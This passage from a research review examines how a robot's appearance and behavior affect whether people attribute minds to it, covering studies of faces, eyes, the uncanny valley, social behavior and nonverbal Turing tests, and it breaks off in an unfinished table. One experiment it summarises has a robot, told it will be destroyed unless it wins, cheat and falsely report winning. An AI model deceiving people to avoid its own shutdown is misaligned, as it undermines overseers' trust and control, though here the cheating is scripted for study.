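A bigger problem is that every image before the midpoint of the series blends two robots, while every image after it contains part of a person. Martini and colleagues acknowledge that the two-line pattern may come from using three source images rather than from a real divide between things with and without minds. The last image is a photo of a human, so someone who gives it a 7 for having a mind isn't attributing a mind to a robot. The steep part of the line may reflect people's growing confidence that they are looking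 at a person. The experiment therefore can't show whether looking human leads people to see a mind in something they know is a machine, which is a question for studies of androids.

### Comparing real robots

Bertram Malle and two colleagues, Beth Phillips and Xuan Zhao, used a large collection of real robots to find out which parts of a humanlike appearance matter. In the slides *Perceived Mind and Morality of Machines*, Malle describes how 1,216 people judged which features each of 251 robots had. The features fell into three groups:

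- surface: skin, hair, eyelashes, eyebrows, nose, clothes and signs of gender
- body: torso, arms, hands, fingers and legs
- face: head, eyes and mouth

Another 144 people judged how human the robots looked, which gave each robot a score from 0 to 100. Nao scores 46, the Robothespian that Koban and Banks used scores 58, and the android Erica scores 90. The three groups of features together predict about 80 percent of the variation in these scores.

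The team then chose 24 of the robots and had 510 people each rate the mental capacities of one of them. Robots that looked more human got higher average ratings, with correlations of 0.60 for affective capacity, 0.52 for social-moral capacity and 0.49 for reality-interaction capacity, which covers perceiving and acting. With only 24 robots, the 95 percent intervals are wide, running from about 0.26 to 0.81 for the highest correlation and from about 0.11 to 0.75 for the lowest. The data therefore support a link between looks and mind attribution, but not the idea that looks matter more for feeling than for acting. The correlations are also based on each robot's average ratings, and would be lower for individual ratings because people disagree about the same robot.

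Malle concludes that people infer specific capacities from specific features. Malle reports seven of the 15 possible links between the three groups of features and five narrower kinds of capacity, with values from 0.54 to 0.75. These values are likely to be overestimates, because they are the strongest of 15 results from a small set of robots. The features are also hard to separate, because the team found no robots with a very humanlike surface, such as skin, hair and clothes, and few facial features. If people see feelings in a robot with skin, the cause could therefore be its eyes.

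### Explanations people expect from a robot

Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, asked people how they would expect a robot to explain its actions, instead of asking them to rate its mind. Each of 180 people in the UK saw a picture of one of three robots: Toyota's HSR, which has one arm and a humanlikeness score of 10; Nao; or Nadine, an android that scores 97. Participants read that the robot did household chores by itself, then wrote the explanation they would expect from it for each of ten actions.

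The researchers sorted the 1,800 answers by whether they implied a mental capacity. The share that did was 64 percent for HSR, 72 percent for Nao and 74 percent for Nadine. Humanlikeness correlated weakly with whether an answer implied a mental capacity (0.176, *p* = .018). Most of the increase came between HSR and Nao, which both plainly look like machines. Martini and colleagues found almost no increase between robots of that kind.

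Kopecka and Such suggest that people spontaneously treat even a machinelike robot as having mental capacities, but are reluctant to say so when asked directly. A simpler explanation may be that the high percentage for every robot reflects how people explain useful actions more than whether they see a mind. Under the study's scoring rules, "The fridge was empty" counted as evidence of perception, and "To keep the plant healthy" counted as evidence of desire. By the same rules, "The room was cold" would be a mental explanation of why a thermostat turned on the heating.

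Only four of the 1,800 answers referred to a feeling, such as the robot being "fed up" of staying indoors. Even Nadine's human face did not lead people to expect emotional reasons for doing the laundry, though the tasks gave them little reason to mention emotions.

### When the less humanlike robot scored higher

In *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, Crowell and colleagues (2019) found that a wheeled robot seemed more human than a humanoid one on one measure, the opposite of what they expected. They showed 99 students a video of someone talking to either Nao, the humanoid, or a PeopleBot, a wheeled robot about 5 feet tall with grippers for arms. Both robots followed the same script and used the same voice, and Nao stood on a table so that their heads were at the same height.

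The students then ranked 14 adjectives by how well each fit the robot. Seven were humanlike traits, such as "thoughtful" and "jealous", and seven described behavior, such as "agile" and "energetic". The humanlike traits ranked higher for the PeopleBot than for Nao (*p* = .02). Crowell and colleagues suggest that Nao's small size made it look like a toy.

The ranking could also have produced this result. Ranks from 1 to 14 always add up to 105, so one group of adjectives can rise only if the other falls. Suppose people find Nao and the PeopleBot equally thoughtful but find Nao more agile because it has legs. "Agile" then moves up Nao's list and pushes "thoughtful" down. The reversal may show only that Nao looked more active.

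Two other measures in the same experiment support this reading. On a checklist where students marked each adjective true or false, so that one answer did not affect another, the robots did not differ significantly on the humanlike adjectives. Students also rated Nao as significantly more expressive. The experiment is weak evidence that a less human appearance leads people to see more mind, and it shows the risk of comparing just two robots.

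### One healthcare robot with three screens

Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues (2013), in *Robots with Display Screens*, also used a PeopleBot but changed only what was on its screen. Thirty people each met the robot three times. Each time, it came into the room, explained how to put on a blood pressure cuff, read out the results and left. The screen showed a humanlike face in one meeting, a silver version of that face with blank holes for eyes in another, and the words "healthcare robot" in another, in an order that varied from person to person.

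After each meeting, participants rated the robot's agency with three questions, about thinking, recognizing emotions and communicating. They rated its experience with three more, about pleasure, pain and consciousness. They also rated the robot from 0 to 100 on several other scales.

| Result | No face | Silver face | Humanlike face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike (0 to 100) | 21.7 | 39.2 | 49.4 |
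| Alive (0 to 100) | 20.5 | 31.3 | 40.6 |
| Eerie (0 to 100) | not asked | 54.5 | 39.7 |
| People who liked it best | 9 | 3 | 18 |

Participants attributed more agency and experience to the robot when it had either face than when it had no face. The difference between the two faces was not significant for agency (*p* = .259) or experience (*p* = .072). The paper's subtitle links the "more humanlike face" to more mind, but the results are stronger evidence for the effect of having any face. With 30 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the two faces.

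Unlike the words on the screen, the faces also had lips that moved in time with the speech, and the humanlike face could blink. One of the three agency questions was about communicating, so a moving mouth could have raised the agency score directly. Testing a still face would help separate the effect of having a face from the effect of seeing it talk. Broadbent and colleagues also told participants that the study was about which robot people preferred, and they showed everyone all three versions, which made the face hard to overlook.

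This experiment still has an advantage over the picture studies, because people rated a robot that had just done something for them. The robot's looks affected their ratings even after a few minutes of contact.

### Adding and removing eyes

The silver face had different skin and eyes, so either could have affected the ratings. Jari Hietanen, Samuli Linnunsalo and Dennis Küster tested the effect of eyes alone in *The impact of eyes on attributions of agency and experience in humanoid robots* (2026). Dolan (2026) reports in *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* that they used an image generator to make 48 realistic pictures of robots, with two versions of each robot, and digitally removed the eyes from one. Two hundred people each rated 24 pictures on questions such as whether the robot could control itself or feel fear. Participants rated robots with eyes higher for both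 agency and experience, and the effect was larger for childlike robots.

In a second experiment, 100 new participants took an implicit association test. About half sorted the pictures along with words about agency, such as "planful" and "mindless", and the rest with words about experience, such as "sensitive" and "unfeeling". Participants sorted faster when robots with eyes were paired with words for having a mental capacity and robots without eyes with words for lacking one.

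The Tampere University press release *Eyes affect our perception of a humanoid robot's mind* (2025) presents this as a sign that eyes affect mind perception at an early, preconscious level. The test shows that the effect isn't limited to what people choose to say on a questionnaire. But people may associate eyes with emotions because they have spent their lives looking at human faces, and they might sort pictures of dolls the same way.

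Removing the eyes from a finished picture may also make a robot look damaged rather than designed without eyes. A third version with a camera or a light bar in place of eyes could show whether people respond to eyes in particular or to any face that looks complete.

Eyes can also change how people interpret a robot's movement. Kawabe, Akiyama and Yokosaka (2025), in *The influence of eye position on the animacy impression*, displayed eyes on top of a moving cube-shaped robot. People rated it as more alive, more intentional and more self-propelled when the eyes were on the side it was moving toward than when they were on another side. The robot had eyes in every case, so the difference came from their position relative to its movement, which a still picture can't show.

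### The uncanny valley

The studies so far mostly suggest that making a robot look more human leads people to see more mind in it. The uncanny valley is a proposed exception to a different rule, that people like robots more as they look more human. In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that liking drops sharply when a robot looks almost but not quite human, then rises again once it is indistinguishable from a person. In this dip, the valley, people find the robot eerie. Mori based his proposal on personal experience and conjecture, not data.

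Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, proposed that seeing a mind in a robot causes the eeriness. They argued that a humanlike appearance leads people to think a machine can feel, which unsettles them in a way that thinking it can act does not. In an experiment that Broadbent and colleagues describe, people watched a video of the robot Kaspar either from the front, where it looks humanlike, or from behind, where it looks mechanical. Those who saw the front credited Kaspar with more experience (the ability to feel) but about the same agency (the ability to act), and the ratings of experience partly explained why they found it uncanny. But the two views differ in more than how humanlike they look, because even a person's face gives more clues to their feelings than the back of their head does.

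The proposal is that a robot's looks lead people to see feelings in it, and that seeing feelings in it makes them uneasy. In *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues tested the second part without using looks, by having people read descriptions of a new generation of robots. Readers found a robot that could feel the eeriest, followed by one that could plan and control itself, and then one with no mind. This is good evidence that the idea of a feeling machine bothers people, but it doesn't show that an android's face bothers people because they think the android can feel.

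Broadbent and colleagues, who included Wegner, found no sign of the second step with their healthcare robot. Eeriness did not significantly correlate with perceived experience for the humanlike face (*r* = −0.21) or the silver one (*r* = −0.004). With 30 people, the 95 percent intervals are wide, about −0.53 to 0.17 and −0.36 to 0.36, so a moderate link is still possible for the silver face. The comparison between the faces is harder to fit with the proposal, because people found the silver face eerier even though its average experience rating was, if anything, lower. The holes where its eyes should have been might explain this. *The eyes are the window to the uncanny valley* suggests that unease about altered eyes may help explain the valley.

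It is also uncertain whether liking drops for almost-human robots. The meta-analysis *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* covers 49 studies with 3,556 participants and 131 sets of robot ratings, all on the Godspeed scales for anthropomorphism and likeability. Liking rose with humanlikeness and then leveled off without dropping. But a third of the ratings were of Nao, and there were almost no average humanlikeness scores above 3.5 out of 5, so the data could hardly test Mori's dip.

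The meta-analysis excluded morphed images, some of which show a dip. Broadbent and colleagues cite work in which morphed faces stopped looking eerie when researchers blended them more carefully, so some of those dips may come from poor blending. In the meta-analysis, humanlikeness explained only about 5 percent of the variation in liking between samples, so it is a weak predictor of how much people will like a robot.

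Liking a robot and seeing a mind in it are different outcomes, so mind attribution may not level off when liking does. A person could find an android creepy because they see more mind in it. A study of looks should therefore measure eeriness separately and not treat it as a sign that people see less mind.

### Why a picture measures expectations

People who rate Nadine's memory from a photo can only guess at it from how human the robot's face looks. The guess may be reasonable, because a company that spends a lot on a lifelike face might also spend a lot on software. But they haven't seen the robot do anything, and they may change their minds once they meet it.

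Broadbent and colleagues cite research in which people lowered their expectations after meeting a robot they had overestimated and raised them after meeting one they had underestimated. Suppose people who see a photo of IVO with a silicone face rate its memory 4.5, and people who see it with a metal face rate it 3.5. Each group then meets the robot it saw, which forgets their names twice. If both ratings fall to 2, looks had a one-point effect on expectations and none on the later judgment. Researchers who collected only the photo ratings would find only the one-point effect.

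This limits how well the picture studies can test Harnad's claim that people judge minds by performance, not looks. Martini and colleagues' participants had no performance to judge, so they had to use looks. Broadbent and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing the claim, since the robot did the same job each time and its screen still affected the ratings. But taking someone's blood pressure reveals nothing about whether a robot can feel pain, so participants may still have been guessing from its face.

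*A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler et al., 2021) combined 78 studies with about 6,000 people. Humanlike design had a positive effect on people's responses overall, but not on perceived safety, empathy or task performance. The overall result combines mind attribution with many other outcomes, so it doesn't settle whether a robot's looks lead people to see a mind in it.

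A researcher can measure expectations and later judgments by having people rate a robot from a photo, then meet it and rate it again. During the meeting, the robot should do something relevant to the capacity being rated, such as remembering or forgetting what a visitor said if that capacity is memory. Some people may stick to their first answer to seem consistent, so half of the participants should skip the photo and rate the robot only after meeting it. If their ratings match the second ratings of those who saw the photo, the first rating probably didn't influence the second.

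## Changing a robot's behavior while its body stays the same

People can see intentions in things that have no face and barely a body. To study how people interpret "situations and activities without the face", the psychologists Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a big triangle, a small triangle and a circle move around. As Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism* recounts, they asked female undergraduates to "write down what happened". Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, while the others wrote about living beings, usually people.

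Viewers also largely agreed about the characters. According to UC San Diego's *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer*, 97 percent of those asked in 1944 described the big triangle as aggressive or a bully, and 75 percent described the circle as fearful or shy. The shapes had no faces, so most of this must come from how they moved. Looks still helped a little, since descriptions of the big triangle included "taking advantage of his size".

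Researchers have since used other films. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* tested 32 new videos on 66 people, and the review *When shapes are more than shapes* reports that clips of 13 to 23 seconds are long enough to tell stories about more than fights. In *Revisiting the Heider and Simmel experiment for social meaning attribution*, people who watched the shapes in a virtual reality headset seemed to form a stronger emotional connection with them than people who watched on a screen.

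People can talk about what a triangle wants without believing it has a mind, just as they can talk about what Donald Duck wants without believing he is real. A robot is a real machine that responds to people, so they might take its apparent intentions more seriously. Researchers can test this by giving one robot two sets of behavior and asking people about its mind.

### A sociable robot on video and in the room

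In *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020) programmed Nao to play the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between three poles. Nao and a person took turns. Nao could not lift the disks, so it told the person where to move them.

The social version of Nao said "we", praised or criticized moves and varied its phrases. It waved, nodded, scratched its head and looked back and forth between the player and the game. It also said it really enjoyed playing. The non-social version looked only at the game, pointed, repeated the same phrases and stated whether a move was optimal. It told players they were the 27th person to play instead of saying it enjoyed the game.

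The researchers first showed videos of one version or the other to people online. They then had 99 people at Uppsala University play against the robot itself. Everyone rated Nao from 1 (not capable at all) to 5 (extremely capable) on 18 mental capacities taken from Gray and colleagues' survey.

| Setting | Non-social robot | Social robot | Difference as *d* | 95% interval for *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
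| Video (61 people) | 1.79 | 2.39 | 0.82 | 0.30 to 1.34 |
| In the room (99 people) | 2.31 | 2.50 | 0.24 | −0.15 to 0.64 |

The difference was significant on video (*p* = .002) but not in the room. The paper's subtitle accordingly says that behavior influences mind perception "in virtual but not real-world environments". But the two intervals overlap between 0.30 and 0.64, so a true effect of 0.5 in both settings would fit the results.

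Testing whether a robot's presence changes the effect of its behavior requires comparing that effect on video and in the room. Social behavior raised ratings by 0.60 points on video and by 0.19 in the room, a difference of 0.41 points. The 95 percent interval for that difference runs from about −0.09 to 0.91, so presence may leave the effect of behavior unchanged or eliminate it. Wallkötter and colleagues also ran this test, got a *p* of .107 and called their explanation tentative.

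The live experiment could also have missed a real effect. If the true *d* in the live setting is 0.24, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in five. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 270 people per group. Testing whether the effect differs between settings would take about 94 people in each of four groups if the gap between the two values of *d* is really 0.58, as it appears here, and about four times as many if the gap is half as large.

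Even a significant gap would not have shown that presence was the cause, because the two experiments differed in many other ways. The online group watched someone else play for about three minutes, while the live group played the game themselves in a 25-minute session. The online group was also older, with an average age of 39 compared with 24. Of the 232 people who completed the online survey, 170 failed an attention check, so those who remained may have been unusual.

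Wallkötter and colleagues argue that age can't explain the result because it didn't correlate with ratings in the live experiment. But nearly everyone in that experiment was in their twenties, so the lack of correlation is weak evidence about how 39-year-olds would have answered.

Unlike the video viewers, the live players had also read a description of Nao before the game. Half read a version that suggested it had a mind, and half read one that played this down. In an earlier online experiment with 77 people, the description changed ratings of a photo of Nao by a *d* of 0.76. Among the live players, the description's effect was only 0.24, the same as for behavior.

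| Average mind rating in the room | Non-social robot | Social robot |
|---|---|---|
| Description played down a mind | 2.15 | 2.47 |
| Description suggested a mind | 2.48 | 2.54 |

Social behavior raised ratings by 0.32 points after the first description and by 0.06 after the second. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it is a reason not to treat 0.24 as the effect of behavior alone. Some players may have expected a mind before Nao did anything.

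Wallkötter and colleagues suggest that any one cue matters less when people meet a robot in person, because they have so much else to go on. The averages also fit a slightly different explanation, that playing with even a dull robot may lead people to credit it with some mental capacities. The social robot scored about the same in both settings, while the non-social robot scored half a point higher in the room. The pooled analyses of presence can't help decide between these explanations, because they did not measure mind attribution.

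Even with a much larger sample, this design couldn't show which capacities the behavior affected, because the single score averages capacities to feel with capacities to plan and act. The two versions also differed in speech, gestures, gaze and feedback all at once, so their effects can't be separated. *I Am Looking for Your Mind* describes a narrower comparison, in which people watched iCub apparently playing solitaire and occasionally turning toward a second screen. In one version iCub reproduced a person's varied head and eye movements from a recording, and in the other it repeated a single pattern. Viewers then took a test of the intentional stance. Any difference in answers between the versions would have to come from how the robot moved its head and eyes.

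### Showing feelings and knowing the answers

Separating kinds of behavior matters because some may not affect mind attribution. In *Dimensions of Anthropomorphism*, Złotowski, Strasser and Bartneck varied a robot's emotions and its intelligence independently. Participants hosted a quiz based on the television show *Jeopardy!*, with a Nao robot as the contestant. They read the robot five clues about the European Union and said whether each answer was right. A hidden person controlled the robot.

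Nao got every answer right for some participants, while for others it gave wrong answers that IBM's quiz computer Watson had considered likely. The emotional version cheered "Yippee" and raised its hands when it was right, or said "Ohh" and lowered its head when it was wrong. The unemotional version said "OK" and moved its hands at random, so that it would seem about as lively as the emotional version. The analysis covered 35 people.

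Participants rated Nao's capacity for emotions such as joy, its general humanlikeness, and how well two lists of traits described it. "Human Nature" traits, such as "curious", "fun-loving" and "nervous", are supposed to separate people from machines, and "Uniquely Human" traits, such as "polite", "organized" and "rude", are supposed to separate them from animals. Złotowski and colleagues link the first list to experience and the second to agency.

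| Average rating | Unemotional | Emotional | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity for emotions (1 to 7) | 1.62 | 2.86 | 2.38 | 2.22 |
| Anthropomorphism (1 to 5) | 1.86 | 2.51 | 2.34 | 2.09 |
| Human Nature traits (1 to 7) | 2.08 | 2.77 | 2.47 | 2.44 |
| Uniquely Human traits (1 to 7) | 3.11 | 2.92 | 2.82 | 3.18 |

Emotional behavior significantly raised the first three ratings. Right answers did not significantly change any of the four ratings, although people noticed them and rated the robot that gave them as more intelligent (4.24 versus 3.13 out of 5).

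The researchers used the emotion ratings only to check that their emotional robot came across as intended. These ratings are the paper's most useful result on mind attribution, because they concern what the robot can feel. Cheering and sighing raised them by more than a point, but only to 2.86, well below the midpoint of 4. People became less sure that Nao feels nothing, but they were still far from believing that it feels joy. The trait ratings are weaker evidence, because someone who calls a robot fun-loving after it shouts "Yippee" may only be describing what it did.

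These results don't rule out an effect of intelligence. Nao's wrong answers still made sense, so even the "unintelligent" robot seemed to understand the questions. The estimated effect of right answers on Uniquely Human traits was a *d* of about 0.40, with a 95 percent interval from roughly −0.27 to 1.07, so the effect could be large. The trait list also leaves out planning and memory, which are central to agency.

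*Understanding Anthropomorphism in the Interaction Between Users and Robots* (Złotowski, 2015) used the quiz again with 40 students in Japan and Robovie, a machinelike robot with a head and arms. This time every participant heard the same three right answers and two wrong ones. Students again gave the emotional robot higher Human Nature ratings (3.70 against 3.11), but they did not rate it as significantly more humanlike.

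At the end, Robovie asked the students to score its performance out of 100. The emotional robot averaged 72.6 and the unemotional one 63.9, although their answers were identical. Złotowski treats the higher score as an implicit sign that people responded to the emotional robot as a social being, because earlier research found that people rate a computer more generously when that same computer asks for the rating. However, people might also give a higher score to a contestant that was more fun to watch.

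### A robot that cheats and a rude interviewer

Cheating might be a better test of a robot's agency than a quiz, since it normally takes a goal and a plan. Złotowski had 52 people play a Japanese game with a robot in which one player points while the other turns their head. The robot loses if it turns the way the person points. Players heard that the robot was a prototype and would be destroyed unless it won at least eight of ten rounds, which gave it an obvious motive to cheat.

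The robot played fairly with half of the players and admitted that it had not won enough. It cheated against the other half in three rounds, by waiting to see the finger or changing direction, and then falsely reported that it had won enough. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, 20 of the 26 players in this second group said the robot had tried to cheat. Four attributed its behavior to technical problems, and two had noticed nothing.

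Yet cheating did not significantly change the robot's agency or experience ratings, or how far people held it morally responsible. The two measures therefore lead to different conclusions, because most players attributed an intention to the robot in the interview, but the questionnaire showed no effect of behavior. Players may have used "it tried to cheat" only as a convenient description. Or they may have meant it, but thought that a robot programmed to play a game could cheat without having much of a mind. With 26 people per group, the questionnaire could also have missed a moderate effect.

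Złotowski's last experiment varied whether a robot was friendly or rude. Each of 58 people had a short neutral chat with a robot and then two practice job interviews with it. The friendly interviewer nodded and made sounds of agreement. The rude one shook its head or used a Japanese expression that signals a lack of interest, and at the end it hinted that the person should apply elsewhere.

People gave the friendly robot higher Human Nature ratings than the rude one (3.21 against 2.67), mainly because the rude robot's ratings fell after the neutral chat while the friendly robot's stayed about the same. But the Human Nature traits include "friendly" and "sociable", so a rude robot loses points for being rude, even if people don't doubt that it has a mind.

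### Friendly, neutral and authoritarian robots

Asking about particular feelings avoids some of this problem. In *Mind Perception in HRI*, Cucciniello, Sangiovanni and colleagues (2023) filmed the humanoid robot Pepper giving an actor an attention test in three styles. Friendly Pepper encouraged him and spoke informally. Authoritarian Pepper stared at him and warned that time was running out. Neutral Pepper gave no feedback and looked away. Each of 146 people watched two of the styles and chose which robot was more capable of each of 18 things.

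Of the 43 people who compared the friendly and authoritarian robots, 41 chose the friendly one for joy and 35 chose it for thought. Most chose the authoritarian robot for negative feelings, with 39 choosing it for rage, 34 for pain and 33 for fear. People matched each robot's feelings to its manner. This pattern would not be visible from the totals for experience alone, which were 6.6 capacities for the friendly robot and 4.4 for the authoritarian one.

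Both expressive robots also got more votes for consciousness than the neutral one, the friendly one by 49 to 11 and the authoritarian one by 33 to 10. Expressive behavior may therefore matter more than kindness, at least for this question. Eye contact could also explain the result, because the neutral robot never looked at the actor. The styles also differed in eye color (yellow, white or red), so the comparison changed the robot's looks along with its behavior.

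The main problem is that people had to choose one of the two robots every time. Someone who thinks neither can feel joy will still pick the friendly one, and that vote counts the same as one from someone who thinks it can. The votes on hunger suggest that this happened. The attention test had nothing to do with food, but 53 of 60 people chose the friendly robot over the neutral one as more capable of hunger. Cucciniello and colleagues suggest that people link hunger with desire and excitement. The participants might also have had no basis for an answer and chosen the robot they liked.

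Cucciniello and colleagues cite an experiment in which a humanoid robot had either a socially engaged or a competitive personality. Scores on a mind perception questionnaire did not differ significantly between the two. Forced choices are useful for showing which of two behaviors fits a feeling better. Researchers need separate ratings with a real zero, such as "not capable at all", to find out whether behavior makes people think a robot has the feeling at all.

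### Telling a person from a program by timing

Some researchers ask people who is controlling the robot. Francesca Ciardo, Davide De Tommaso and Agnieszka Wykowska, then at the Italian Institute of Technology, did this in 2022 with a nonverbal Turing test. Two participants in different rooms each sat next to an iCub and watched colored shapes on a screen. Each participant pressed a button for one color, and the robot beside them pressed one for the other. Sometimes a program timed the robot's presses, and sometimes the participant in the other room did.

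IIT's *Human-like features in robot behaviour* explains that the program slightly varied an average human response profile. Its reaction times stayed within the human range but were not spread out the way a person's are. This was a harder test than some earlier experiments, described in *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition*, in which a programmed robot always waited the same time before it pointed or looked at something. Anyone who noticed that regularity could have picked out the program.

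After 100 trials, participants judged whether a person or a program had been in control. They recognized a person more often than chance but did no better than chance at recognizing the program, and the researchers concluded that the robot had passed the test.

That conclusion depends on looking at the two kinds of trial separately. Suppose participants answer "person" 60 percent of the time when a person is in control. If they also answer "person" 60 percent of the time for the program, they can't tell the two apart and lean toward "person". If they answer "person" 50 percent of the time for the program, they are at chance on those trials but can tell the two apart to some extent, so the robot would fail by Harnad's standard.

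News reports differ on this point. Wells reports in *A new robotic twist on the “Turing test” fools human subjects* that people were right about the program 50 percent of the time. Popular Science's *How an AI managed to confuse humans in an imitation game* reports that they were wrong more than half the time. The difference matters because the first version implies that people had some ability to tell the program from a person, while the second may mean that they had none.

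Richer movement gives people more cues for telling a person from a program. In *A dual recurrent neural network model of human-like motion for artificial agents*, people played a mirror game in virtual reality, in which one player leads and the other follows. They correctly identified their partner as a person or a program in about 74 percent of interactions. Errors depended partly on differences in acceleration, perhaps because the program could not sustain rapid changes of speed.

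Two of the judges were always right, while six were wrong most of the time. A judge who is consistently wrong may well notice a difference but mislabel it, for instance by assuming that smoother movement must be human. Averaging that judge's score with an accurate judge's could give 50 percent, even though both can distinguish a person from a program. Researchers should therefore report each judge's results as well as the average.

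### When people answer "AI" whoever is in control

The Turing test of the robot IVO in Barcelona, described earlier, shows how much a bias toward one answer can matter. Visitors usually answered "AI" whether a person or an AI controlled the robot, and they were right about half the time.

Hriscu and colleagues collected 53 "AI" answers in the language model's 68 interactions and 50 in the human operator's 68. With equal numbers of both kinds of interaction, accuracy is

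accuracy = ½ × (share of "AI" answers for the AI + 1 − share of "AI" answers for the person)

Whenever the two shares are equal, accuracy is 50 percent, whatever the shares are.

| Case | "AI" answers for the AI | "AI" answers for the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges always answer "AI" | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Judges toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Judges nearly always answer "human" | 10% | 10% | 50% |
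| IVO's visitors | 78% | 74% | 52% |

Only in the third case would the machine usually pass for a person. IVO's visitors were much closer to the first.

Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates the ability to tell two things apart from a tendency to favor one answer. Its usual measure of that ability is *d*′ (not the effect size *d*), which is the difference between the two shares after each is converted to a position on the normal curve. Here *d*′ is about 0.14. Zero means no ability, and an unbiased judge who is right 75 percent of the time has a *d*′ of about 1.35.

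The shares differ by about 4 percentage points, but this estimate is imprecise. Its 95 percent interval runs from roughly −10 to 19 if all 136 answers are independent. But each visitor gave four of those answers, always about the same operator. If every visitor had repeated their first answer, there would be only 34 independent judgments, and the interval would widen to about −24 to 33. So the visitors might have been moderately able to tell the operators apart.

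Judges who answer "AI" three times in four will misidentify a human operator more often than an AI, even if both behave identically. The visitors' strong leaning toward "AI" could therefore explain why Hriscu and colleagues found that people misidentified the human operator significantly more often. There is also no sign that the model's hallucinations, in which it answered questions that its material did not cover, made any difference. The researchers write that the hallucinations clearly revealed it as an AI, but visitors correctly answered "AI" in six of the eight interactions with a hallucination, or 75 percent, compared with 78 percent of all the model's interactions.

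The setup may have encouraged visitors to answer "AI". The human operators typed their replies, and the model's replies were delayed to match their pace, by about 19 seconds for 60 characters. People rarely stay silent that long when asked a question aloud. Copying a human's timing makes a robot seem human only if people expect that timing in the situation. The operators also had instructions to stick to a document about the building, and visitors' comments suggest that this sometimes made them sound like machines.

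More movement made no detectable difference to how accurately visitors judged who was operating IVO, or to the pattern of their errors. In half of the interactions IVO only held out its arm, and in the other half it also approached the visitor, followed their head movements and, in the delivery task, drove off with the parcel. There was little reason to expect accuracy to change, since both operators used the same movement programs. The unchanged pattern of errors is more informative, because it suggests that the added movement did not make people much more likely to think a human was operating the robot. But this was a judgment about the operator, and visitors could still have thought that the moving robot had more of a mind of its own.

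If people tend to favor one answer, having them compare the two directly can help. Jones and Bergen's judges had to pick the human from a pair, so they couldn't answer "AI" for both. Visitors to IVO could meet it twice, once with each operator and in random order, and then say which time a person was in control.

Researchers can also study what makes people more likely to answer "human", instead of scoring their accuracy. In *A Non-Verbal Turing Test*, people had to decide whether a person or a computer was controlling a virtual character's gaze, though it was always a computer. The researchers varied how many times out of six the character looked where the participant was looking, from zero to all six. They also told different groups that the supposed other person was naive, cooperative or competitive. A constant bias toward one answer affects every level of gaze-following equally, so it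 can't produce a difference between them.

The newer proposal *React to This (RTT)* (2025) would have a judge interact with a robot for one minute, without relying on words, and decide whether a person is controlling it remotely. The robot passes if the judge wrongly decides that a person is. A judge who always suspects a hidden operator would pass every robot, however badly it behaved, and a judge like most of IVO's visitors would fail nearly all of them. The test therefore also needs trials in which a person does control the robot, and a passing score should mean that judges answer "person" about equally often in both kinds of trial.

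## Setting looks against behavior in one experiment

Broadbent and colleagues changed a robot's face but kept its body and job the same, while Złotowski and colleagues changed a robot's behavior but not its looks. Both changes raised ratings of what the robot could feel. But we can't tell from these results whether looks or behavior matters more, because the experiments used different robots, tasks and questions. To compare the two, researchers have to vary both in one experiment.

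### Four robots instead of two

In a crossed design, researchers combine every version of the robot's looks with every version of its behavior. Suppose IVO has either a metal or a silicone face, and either forgets or remembers what visitors tell it. That makes four robots. Fifty visitors meet each one and rate its agency from 1 to 7, with these invented averages:

| Average agency rating | Forgets | Remembers |
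|---|---|---|
| Metal face | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Silicone face | 2.6 | 4.4 |

The main effect of looks is the difference between the faces, averaged over both kinds of behavior. The silicone versions average (2.6 + 4.4) / 2 = 3.5 and the metal ones (2.0 + 3.0) / 2 = 2.5, so the effect is 1.0 point. The main effect of behavior is (3.0 + 4.4) / 2 − (2.0 + 2.6) / 2 = 1.4 points.

Two changes interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Remembering raises these visitors' ratings of IVO by 1.8 points when it has the humanlike silicone face and by 1.0 when it has the metal face, so the interaction is 0.8 points.

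If the team had tested only the forgetful metal robot and the silicone robot with a good memory, it would have found a difference of 2.4 points but could not have divided it between looks and behavior. Testing the two mismatched robots as well makes that possible. The main effect of behavior minus the main effect of looks always equals the score of the metal robot with a good memory minus the score of the forgetful silicone robot, here 3.0 − 2.6 = 0.4. Behavior therefore matters more than looks if people see more mind in a machinelike robot that behaves well than in a humanlike robot that behaves badly.

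If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.28 points for each main effect, 0.39 for the difference between them and 0.55 for the interaction. Even with 200 visitors, the team could barely conclude that behavior mattered more than looks.

### How the size of each change can decide the result

That conclusion would apply only to these two faces and these two kinds of memory. If the team had used a very lifelike android head instead of the silicone face, the effect of looks might have been 2.0 points. That would be 0.6 points larger than the effect of behavior, even though visitors would be judging minds in the same way. The team could then reverse the result by giving IVO a more impressive memory. Researchers who make a large change in looks and a small one in behavior have largely decided the result in advance.

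Measuring the change in looks as a percentage doesn't solve this. Kopecka and Such point out that Martini and colleagues' study left out behavior. In that study, ratings hardly rose until a face was partly human and then rose steeply. So making a face 20 percentage points more human could matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on how human it was to begin with.

### Humanlike faces and reliable gazes

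Abubshait and Wiese (2017), in *You Look Human, But Act Like a Machine*, varied the looks and behavior of an on-screen face independently. They blended a photo of a man with a picture of a robot's head and used two of the blends, one 80 percent human and one 20 percent human. On each trial, the face looked left or right, and half a second later the letter F or T appeared on one side. Participants pressed a key to identify the letter. The letter appeared on the side the face had looked toward 80 percent of the time for 32 participants and 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, for the other 31. Everyone did 160 trials with each face.

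People usually react faster to something that appears where a face is looking. The size of this advantage, in milliseconds, shows how strongly they follow the gaze. Participants also answered "Do you think this agent has a mind?" on an eight-point scale, before and after the trials with each face.

| Outcome | Humanlike or robotlike face | Reliable or random gaze |
|---|---|---|
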